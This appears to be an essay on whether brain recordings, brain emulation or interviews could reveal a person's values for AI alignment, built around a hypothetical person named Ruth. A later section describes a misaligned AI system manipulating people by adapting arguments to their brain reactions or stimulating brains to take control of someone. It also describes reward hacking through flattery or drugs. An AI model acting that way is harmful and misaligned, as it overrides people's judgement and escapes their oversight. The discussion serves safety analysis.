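Suppose a decoder's output indicates that Ruth cares little about animals and mostly wants to think of herself as kind. She denies it. If researchers dismiss her denial because people misjudge themselves, they can look at her behaviour. She rarely eats meat, but they could dismiss that too, since she may be trying to impress her friends. They could look for evidence in a second brain measure, but they would first have to show that it detects concern for animals, and the obvious way to do that is to check it against what people say and do. If the researchers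 count neither as evidence, they can't tell whether the decoder is accurate.

This is a regress only if they reject these sources completely. People could improve thermometers without a perfect thermometer to start from, partly by checking whether different instruments agreed. Similarly, researchers could compare imperfect measures of a value. Suppose reports, conduct and a decoder all reflect the same value, with independent errors. The square of the decoder's correlation with the true value is then

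$$\rho_D^2 = \frac{r_{DR}\; r_{DC}}{r_{RC}} ,$$

where $r_{DR}$ is the correlation between the decoder and reports, $r_{DC}$ is the correlation between the decoder and conduct, and $r_{RC}$ is the correlation between reports and conduct. If these are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.48, then $\rho_D^2 = 0.25$, so the decoder correlates at 0.5 with a value that nobody has measured directly.

The assumption of independent errors is easy to violate. A decoder trained on people's reports may learn to reproduce their self-flattery. That could raise $r_{DR}$ to 0.60, which would raise the decoder's estimated correlation with the true value to 0.61 even though the decoder had become no better at detecting that value. The calculation also cannot show whether the three measures share a value or something else, such as a wish to seem kind.

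Experiments can help identify a person's motives. Lindsay suggests judging an explanation of a neural network by whether its predictions come true when researchers change the network, which works even if nobody knows the right explanation beforehand. Similarly, if the decoder finds that Ruth avoids meat to impress her friends, we would expect her to eat more meat when they won't find out. A correct prediction would be good evidence about her motives, but it would not show whether she approved of them.

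If "values" means the standards Ruth would endorse on reflection, her considered judgement must carry some weight. Researchers could show her the decoder's conclusion and the evidence for it, give her time to think, and ask whether she accepts the conclusion. This would still rely on what she says, but would be more informative than a quick questionnaire answer.

Choice blindness suggests that people might also endorse a false conclusion. Researchers could test this by mixing genuine conclusions with invented ones, without telling Ruth or the interviewer which were which. If she accepted 80% of the genuine conclusions and 70% of the invented ones, her acceptance would multiply the odds that a conclusion was genuine by only 1.14. If she instead accepted 10% of the invented ones, it would multiply the odds by eight. The researchers would have to tell Ruth afterwards which conclusions were invented,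 because in some choice blindness experiments people's later preferences shifted towards the choice they wrongly believed they had made.

Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that reflection can settle what a person values. They cite evidence that trivial details, such as the order of the questions, change how people assess their own values, and that some people change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument. Philosophers have proposed *reflective equilibrium*, in which someone adjusts her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this and similar proposals are underdefined and disputed.

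Suppose Ruth would come to accept small free-range farms if she talked to farmers before campaigners, but would oppose all animal farming if she talked to the campaigners first. A recording of every neural spike in both cases couldn't determine which conclusion was really hers, because she would sincerely endorse each one. Researchers could reasonably report only the views she would hold either way, such as opposition to battery cages, and leave the rest undecided.

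## What capturing a person's values would take

Researchers would need far more evidence about Ruth than anyone now collects, even to report only the views she would hold either way. They could add brain recordings to the text and ratings used to train AI models, build a computer model of her whole brain, or ask her better questions. Brain recordings are available today, but nobody has shown that they reveal more about values than the same effort spent on ratings. A model of her whole brain might leave out very little, but nobody has yet built a convincing model of even a worm with 302 neurons. Asking questions takes little effort and works fairly well, but it captures only what she can and will say.

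### Adding brain signals to AI training

In 2021 the philosopher Robert Long described three ways in which brain-computer interfaces might give AI developers more or better data about people. A model that learns to imitate people's writing could also learn to predict some of the writers' brain activity, in the hope that it would come to think as they did. When people judge a model's answers, developers could record their brain responses as well as their verdicts. And a system that tries to infer what people want from their behaviour could use brain data to rule out some of the goals that fit that behaviour equally well.

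Recording reactions is attractive partly because people have several at once. Ruth might find an answer useful, slightly condescending and a bit funny, and she won't want to fill in fifteen scales each time. But developers would first have to learn which brain signal goes with feeling condescended to, presumably by asking people when they felt that way. Long didn't settle whether the result would be much better than asking for a rating from one to ten. He added that facial expressions, pupil size and heart rate could also provide information about people's reactions.

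Donoso makes a more detailed proposal, which he calls reinforcement learning from human brain. In the usual training on human feedback, a reward model gives two answers the scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, and predicts that a rater will prefer answer $A$ with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}} .$$

Developers adjust the reward model until it fits the raters' choices. Donoso suggests using brain signals to estimate how confident a rater was, and giving her confident choices more weight. One way to do this would be to minimise

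$$-\sum_i c_i \log P_i ,$$

where $P_i$ is the probability that the reward model gave to her $i$-th choice and $c_i$ is her confidence. A choice Ruth made with a confidence of 0.9 would then count three times as much as one she made with a confidence of 0.3. Signs of dislike could also lower an answer's score, and eye tracking could show which sentence she was reading at the time.

Raters can also report their confidence by moving a slider. A brain signal would be worth recording only if it were more accurate than the slider or saved the rater a lot of effort. Donoso thinks adding EEG to a rating session would cost little, and that fMRI would be more expensive and less comfortable but pick up more of the relevant signals.

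His other proposal, chain of thought from human brain, concerns reasoning. Language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Donoso would record people while they solve problems, and estimate how reliable they find their current approach and how attractive the alternatives seem. A model could learn from this when to continue with an approach and when to try another. He acknowledges that a hard problem can take someone days, much longer than a scanning session. The method might make a model reason more like Ruth, but it wouldn't reveal what she wants to achieve.

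Donoso tested neither proposal. He argues that training can tolerate noisy recordings because developers can use patterns that hold across a group. His argument is reasonable if they want to know how people in general respond, but not if they want to know how a particular person, such as Ruth, responds.

### Experiments on learning from brain signals

Most experiments that use brain signals as rewards rely on the *error-related potential*, an EEG response that occurs when someone notices a mistake. The response is automatic, so the observer doesn't have to press a button. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) notes that earlier systems mostly treated this response as a yes-or-no signal, and that many had to be calibrated for each user.

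Thorsten Zander, a professor at Brandenburg University of Technology, coined the term "passive brain-computer interface" for devices that detect a person's mental state without any effort from them. In a 2016 experiment, he and his colleagues had people watch a cursor move around a grid. The computer used their EEG responses to infer which moves they expected, and steered the cursor towards the target although nobody was trying to control it. Zander, who co-founded a company in this field, Zander Labs, suggests in the Foresight Institute podcast *Teaching AI empathy using brain signals* that such devices may offer the most concrete path to solving AI alignment.

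Everyone in the cursor experiment had been told what the target was. An error response shows that something went against a person's expectations, which is different from going against her values. If a robot unexpectedly did Ruth a favour, she might well show a similar response.

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, trained a simulated robot arm to move an object past obstacles. The arm's ordinary reward depended only on success and collisions. They added a term for the error signal:

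$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,(0.5 - p) ,$$

where $p$ is the decoder's estimate of the probability that an observer would see the latest movement as a mistake, and $\alpha$ sets how much this counts. With the ordinary reward alone, the arm succeeded 22% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.3$ it succeeded 37% of the time, but with $\alpha = 0.5$ only 14%, probably because the noise in the EEG signal had become too influential. Results varied widely around these averages.

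The recordings came from an older dataset of twelve people watching robot actions, so nobody was reacting to this arm as it learned. Kim and colleagues don't explain how they matched the old recordings to the new movements. They also compared learning from the EEG signal with learning from very little feedback, but not with learning from a person's button presses.

Suppose an EEG decoder can tell whether someone noticed an error 70% of the time, and that errors and correct movements are equally common. Each EEG response then gives about 0.12 bits of information. A button press that is right 95% of the time gives about 0.71 bits, as much as six EEG responses. EEG could still be useful where pressing a button would interrupt the person's work, or where events come too quickly for her to judge each one.

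Evidence on moral judgement is weaker still. In the fMRI experiment on moral decisions that Mineault and colleagues mention, participants read short scenarios and rated how moral the actions were from one to four. The researchers trained four language models on a standard set of moral questions, both with and without the brain data. Adding the brain data didn't consistently improve the models' performance on the questions. One model gained between 1 and 2.5 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. But the models also didn't get better at predicting the brain activity, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a model did learn from it.

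Models can learn to predict brain activity better in other areas. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports training speech models on fMRI from several people who heard the same material. This improved the models' match to brain responses by up to 50% and cut the data needed from a new person to a fifth. However, better predictions of Ruth's brain response to a story about a farm don't necessarily reveal whether she approves of the farmer.

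The amount of data may also be a problem. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) states that a general-purpose model of brain recordings requires tens of thousands of hours of data. By contrast, one of the two fMRI datasets in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) contains about 40 minutes of recordings from each of eight people as they read a chapter of *Harry Potter*.

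None of these experiments compared brain data with the same effort spent on ratings. A fair test would pay two groups of raters for the same number of hours, record EEG from only one group, and compare how well models trained on each group's data predict new judgements. If fitting the EEG cap took 20 minutes of a two-hour session, the remaining 100 minutes would have to be 20% more informative per minute to match two hours of ratings alone, before counting the cost of the equipment. Gwern, who likes the idea of training on brain data, suspects in *WBE and DRL* that a more straightforward method with a much larger amount of ordinary data would usually work too. For now, ratings look like the better use of money for most purposes.

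### What half an hour of recording adds

Long credits the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger with asking how much meaningful data a person with a brain-computer interface would produce in 30 minutes, compared with someone typing. At the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for behaviour, half an hour of typing produces 18,000 bits, or about two kilobytes.

Implants produce far more. Neuralink gives the N1's output as 1,024 electrodes, each measured 20,000 times a second at 10 bits per measurement. Over half an hour, that comes to

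$$1{,}024 \times 20{,}000 \times 10 \times 1{,}800 \approx 369\ \text{billion bits},$$

or 46 gigabytes. The implant can transmit only about one million bits per second, so Neuralink set a public challenge to compress the recordings more than 200 times. An ordinary zip file shrinks them only 2.2 times. *Spikey* (2024), one entry, achieved a factor of 3.5 without losing any data, which its author believes is close to the limit.

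| Source | Bits in 30 minutes | Multiple of typing |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | 18,000 | 1 |
| N1, as much as it can transmit | 1.8 billion | 100,000 |
| N1, compressed 3.5 times without loss | 105 billion | 5.8 million |
| N1, raw | 369 billion | 20 million |

The raw figure measures how much data the implant records, regardless of what the data represents. An N1 in a dish of salt water would also produce 369 billion bits. Lossless compression removes only the predictable part of a signal, so most of the random noise stays in the compressed file. Even the real spikes come from the motor cortex and would mostly add detail about how Ruth moved her fingers.

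The quantity that matters is how much the recording $B$ reduces uncertainty about her values $V$, once researchers have read what she typed, $T$:

$$I(V; B \mid T) = H(V \mid T) - H(V \mid T, B) .$$

A recording can't add more information about a person's values than $H(V \mid T)$, the uncertainty that remains after reading the person's text. If a complete description of Ruth's values takes 5,000 bits and her typing has already supplied 2,000, no recording could add more than 3,000 bits about her values, whether it contained a million bits or 369 billion.

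Existing results allow a rough guess at how much information scans add today, at least for preferences. In the study of food packaging, brain activity predicted which of two packages people would choose 61.2% of the time. That gives about 0.04 bits per pair, so at one pair every ten seconds, half an hour would yield about 7 bits. An EEG decoder that was 70% accurate and got a response every two seconds would yield about 107 bits in the same time. Both figures assume the errors are independent and the two outcomes are equally likely. They also include information that Ruth could have typed, so the true addition is probably smaller. Today's evidence therefore suggests tens of bits rather than billions, though a better decoder could do much better.

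### Emulating a whole brain

A *whole brain emulation* is a computer model of one brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Researchers could learn about Ruth's values by asking an emulation of her questions or putting it in situations she never encountered, without having to find where those values are in the model. They could also let it meet farmers first in one run and animal campaigners first in another, and see which of its opinions stayed the same.

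Researchers would first need a map of how the person's neurons connect. To make one, they currently cut a preserved brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph each with an electron microscope, and use software to trace the neurons from slice to slice. This destroys the brain. They would also need to know how strong each synapse is. Larger synapses tend to be stronger, but strength also depends on molecules that these images don't show.

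Neurons with the same inputs can still respond differently, so a brain emulation needs the electrical properties of each cell. It also has to include chemicals that spread through the tissue and change the behavior of many neurons at once. Recordings of living brains could help estimate these properties and effects. Synapses also change with experience, and an emulation that left this out couldn't learn or change its mind.

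The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* divides brain emulation into recording neural activity, mapping the brain's wiring, and running the resulting model on a computer. Progress on all three has been fastest in small animals.

| Animal | Structure | Activity and simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | All 302 neurons, first mapped in 1986 | A 2024 simulation put a detailed model of 136 neurons in a virtual body |
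| Fruit fly | About 139,000 neurons in a female's brain (2024) and 167,000 in a male's brain and nerve cord (2025) | A 2024 model based on the wiring predicted which neurons control feeding and grooming; in March 2026 the company Eon Systems reported linking a fly-brain model to a simulated body |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with over 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses (2025) | Recordings of about 75,000 neurons in the same tissue; a separate 2025 simulation of the whole cortex had about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses |
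| Human | One cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, with about 150 million synapses (2024) | No emulation |

Experiments on the worm show that relying on wiring alone is risky. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated its neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The wiring diagram often failed to predict the responses, partly because neurons also signal by releasing chemicals outside synapses. Results from the fly are somewhat more encouraging, because a simple model that treated all neurons as electrically alike still made many correct predictions about feeding. But feeding reflexes are largely innate, while Ruth's concern for animals is at least partly learned, so it probably depends more on the strengths of particular synapses.

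The mouse simulation used typical wiring from many animals, so it couldn't show what any particular mouse had learned. The mapped cubic millimetre came from one mouse, and recordings from the same tissue let researchers compare its structure with its activity. But the human cortex has a volume of about 550,000 cubic millimetres. The images of the human sample took up 1,400 terabytes, so imaging the whole cortex at that resolution would produce about 770 million terabytes. A laboratory that mapped one cubic millimetre a day would need about 1,500 years to finish. The work could take less time if many laboratories shared it and automated tracing kept improving.

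Because scanning destroys the brain, researchers would have to test the emulation against evidence collected while Ruth was alive. They could record her answers, choices and brain activity over several months, withhold half of these records from the people building the emulation, and check whether it agreed with Ruth as often as she agreed with herself when retested. Fluent conversation wouldn't be enough to show that the emulation shared her values, because if the model slightly misrepresented the effects of dopamine, for example, the emulation might remember everything Ruth knew but want different things.

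An emulation might also be conscious, in which case putting it through thousands of moral dilemmas could be cruel. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* lists sampling bias as another risk, since the first people emulated may not be representative of other people.

### Asking better questions

Language models can already imitate individuals much more cheaply. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults to match the population on characteristics such as age, race and party. An AI interviewed each person by voice for about two hours about their life and views on society. Participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later.

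In the 2026 revision of the study, the researchers gave each interview transcript to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, and told it to answer as that person would. They tested it on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. They removed questions that overlapped too closely with the interview.

People don't always give the same answer twice, so 100% accuracy is the wrong target. The last column below shows how much of the gap each method closes between the accuracy of always giving the most common answer and the accuracy with which participants matched their own earlier answers.

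| What the prediction uses | Correct | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Age, race and other demographic facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The same, with a model trained on other people's answers | 75.2% | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

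An earlier version of the study produced a widely repeated figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was the replicas' accuracy divided by participants' accuracy in matching their own earlier answers. That measure is rather flattering, since always giving the most common answer would score 75% by the same calculation with the newer figures.

Interviews and surveys also improved predictions of personality, but not of behaviour in the economic games. In the games, the replicas' error was 0.27 with only demographic facts and 0.29 with the interviews and surveys. On the same scale, participants' own choices differed by an average of 0.21 between the two sessions. The replicas chose the option that would earn the most money more often than real people did. A replica of Ruth might therefore correctly predict that she would say hens deserve better lives, but be wrong about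 whether she would pay an extra £2 for free-range eggs.

*Identity from the Outside* also points out that the study did not test whether a replica could pass for its original in a live conversation, whether a close friend would recognise it, or whether it would keep up as the person changed. These tests may be harder than a survey, but they are much easier to carry out than tests of an emulation.

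In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern argues that asking people questions could reveal much more about their values, because people don't differ in very complicated ways. He thinks describing the main differences in personality and moral values requires "perhaps kilobits of information" (thousands of bits). He proposes a personal AI system that learns one user's values and asks her whenever it is unsure what she would want.

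This number is Gwern's rough guess, and it depends on having what he calls an adequate encoding. Thirty-three bits are enough to pick Ruth out of a complete list of the world's eight billion people, but they are useless without the list. Similarly, a few thousand bits could describe Ruth's values only when combined with a model of how people's values tend to vary. Even then, they might miss commitments that come from her own history, such as a promise to look after her father's dog.

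If kilobits are enough to capture a person's values, an interview is long enough. The transcripts in the study by Park and colleagues averaged 6,491 words, or about 32,000 bits at five characters per word and one bit per character. Yet replicas made from the interviews closed only half the gap. Much of an interview is about things other than values, and the model may not use all the relevant parts.

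Better questions could get more information from each answer. Suppose the lowest price Ruth would accept to give up a chicken sandwich is between nothing and £10.24. If an interviewer starts at £5.12 and halves the remaining range with each question, ten answers find her price to the nearest penny. Asking about ten random prices would leave an average range of about £1.71. Gwern suggests training models on existing psychological tests to find short sequences of informative questions. Real gains would be smaller, since people answer inconsistently and often have no exact price in mind. An interviewer could also use this approach to look for cases where Ruth's principles conflict, and ask her to think about them.

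Interviews will still miss things that Ruth hides, misremembers or has never noticed about herself. Gwern thinks brain data may eventually help capture knowledge that people can't put into words, but he considers it an open question whether the data would be useful for personal AI systems. It probably makes sense to interview someone first, and to record her brain only if questions and observation can't resolve a particular uncertainty.

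### Whether AI systems should have access to brains

Brain data could also help an AI system manipulate people. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the blogger niplav worries most about devices that can stimulate the brain as well as record from it. People have long practice resisting manipulation through speech, but none resisting direct interference with their neurons. A misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with its users', might take control of a person and use her to act in the world.

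niplav thinks using devices that only record removes the danger of direct takeover, although a system could still learn about human psychology more quickly. That danger seems fairly serious, because a system that can choose what Ruth sees and also observe her automatic reactions could show her many versions of an argument and keep the ones that provoked the least resistance. Zander's podcast discusses a similar risk, that social networks could use unconscious brain reactions to manipulate political opinions, and suggests that regulation alone is unlikely to prevent it.

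Developers could reduce this risk by collecting recordings in separate sessions, training a reward model on them, and never giving the deployed system live access to anyone's brain. The system then couldn't adapt its arguments to Ruth's reactions from moment to moment, though it could still learn general facts about which messages work on people.

An AI system rewarded for a brain signal of pleasure might learn to produce pleasure through flattery or drugs, even if people would object on reflection. This problem could affect one idea from the 2023 workshop, which was to measure well-being across humanity with brain-computer interfaces and use it to guide AI systems. Ratings have the same weakness, because people also rate flattery highly. Brain data might help if they revealed that a rater felt uneasy about an answer she had praised, but developers would have to investigate the unease rather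 than just train the system to minimise it.

### Whether the hardware would arrive in time

Participants in the 2023 workshop expected the methods with the most potential for AI alignment to be the least feasible and take the longest. They therefore worried that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, might arrive before the hardware was ready. Implants need years of safety testing, while AI developers can release software much faster.

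The workshop's write-up lists several replies. Funders could concentrate on technologies that might be ready in time, medical uses could attract more money, and AI developers could slow down, though this would require cooperation against their financial interests. Methods that record from the whole brain at low resolution can also be useful while they improve. This last reply is a good one for EEG and fMRI, which already exist, but it is much weaker for whole brain emulation, because an incomplete map of Ruth's brain might reveal nothing about her values.

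AI could also speed up neuroscience, for example by tracing neurons or improving decoders. But if emulation becomes feasible only because very capable AI systems do most of the research, people will have to decide whether to trust those systems before they can use emulations to align them.

Brain data may also make AI more capable without making it safer. Donoso hopes that his strategy will bring AI closer to general intelligence and eventually superintelligence. The workshop's write-up suggests that a technology shouldn't count as an approach to alignment if it improves capabilities more than safety. niplav adds that most proposals to "merge" people with AI amount to faster interaction. If an interface made human supervisors twice as fast, an AI system that also became twice as fast would cancel the benefit. He concludes that brain-computer interfaces are somewhat more promising than he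 first thought, but still prefers research on how AI models work internally.

### What each target requires

The requirements below are for learning about one person. The fifth row matters because brain data are worth collecting only if they add information that cheaper evidence lacks.

| | Mental content | Preference | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to learn | What a thought, image or feeling is about now | Which option she ranks higher | A lasting standard that she would endorse on reflection |
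| Brain data | Activity while she has the thought, in the areas that represent it | Repeated responses to each option | Responses in many kinds of situation, or the structure that produces them |
| Training examples | Known words and pictures, plus reports of private thoughts | Choices with real consequences | People who hold the value but differ in other ways |
| Ground truth | The stimulus, or a report soon after a random beep | Later choices, including unobserved ones | Considered judgement, conduct over time and experiments on motives, with none of them decisive |
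| What brain data must beat | A language model that knows her habits | Ratings collected before the choice | A long interview with well-chosen questions |
| What exists | Accurate decoding of attempted speech with implants, partial decoding of cued inner speech and imagery, and no running account of free thought | Predictions from scans that are somewhat better than chance, and usually worse than ratings | Replicas that predict many survey answers, but no validated decoder of an individual's values |
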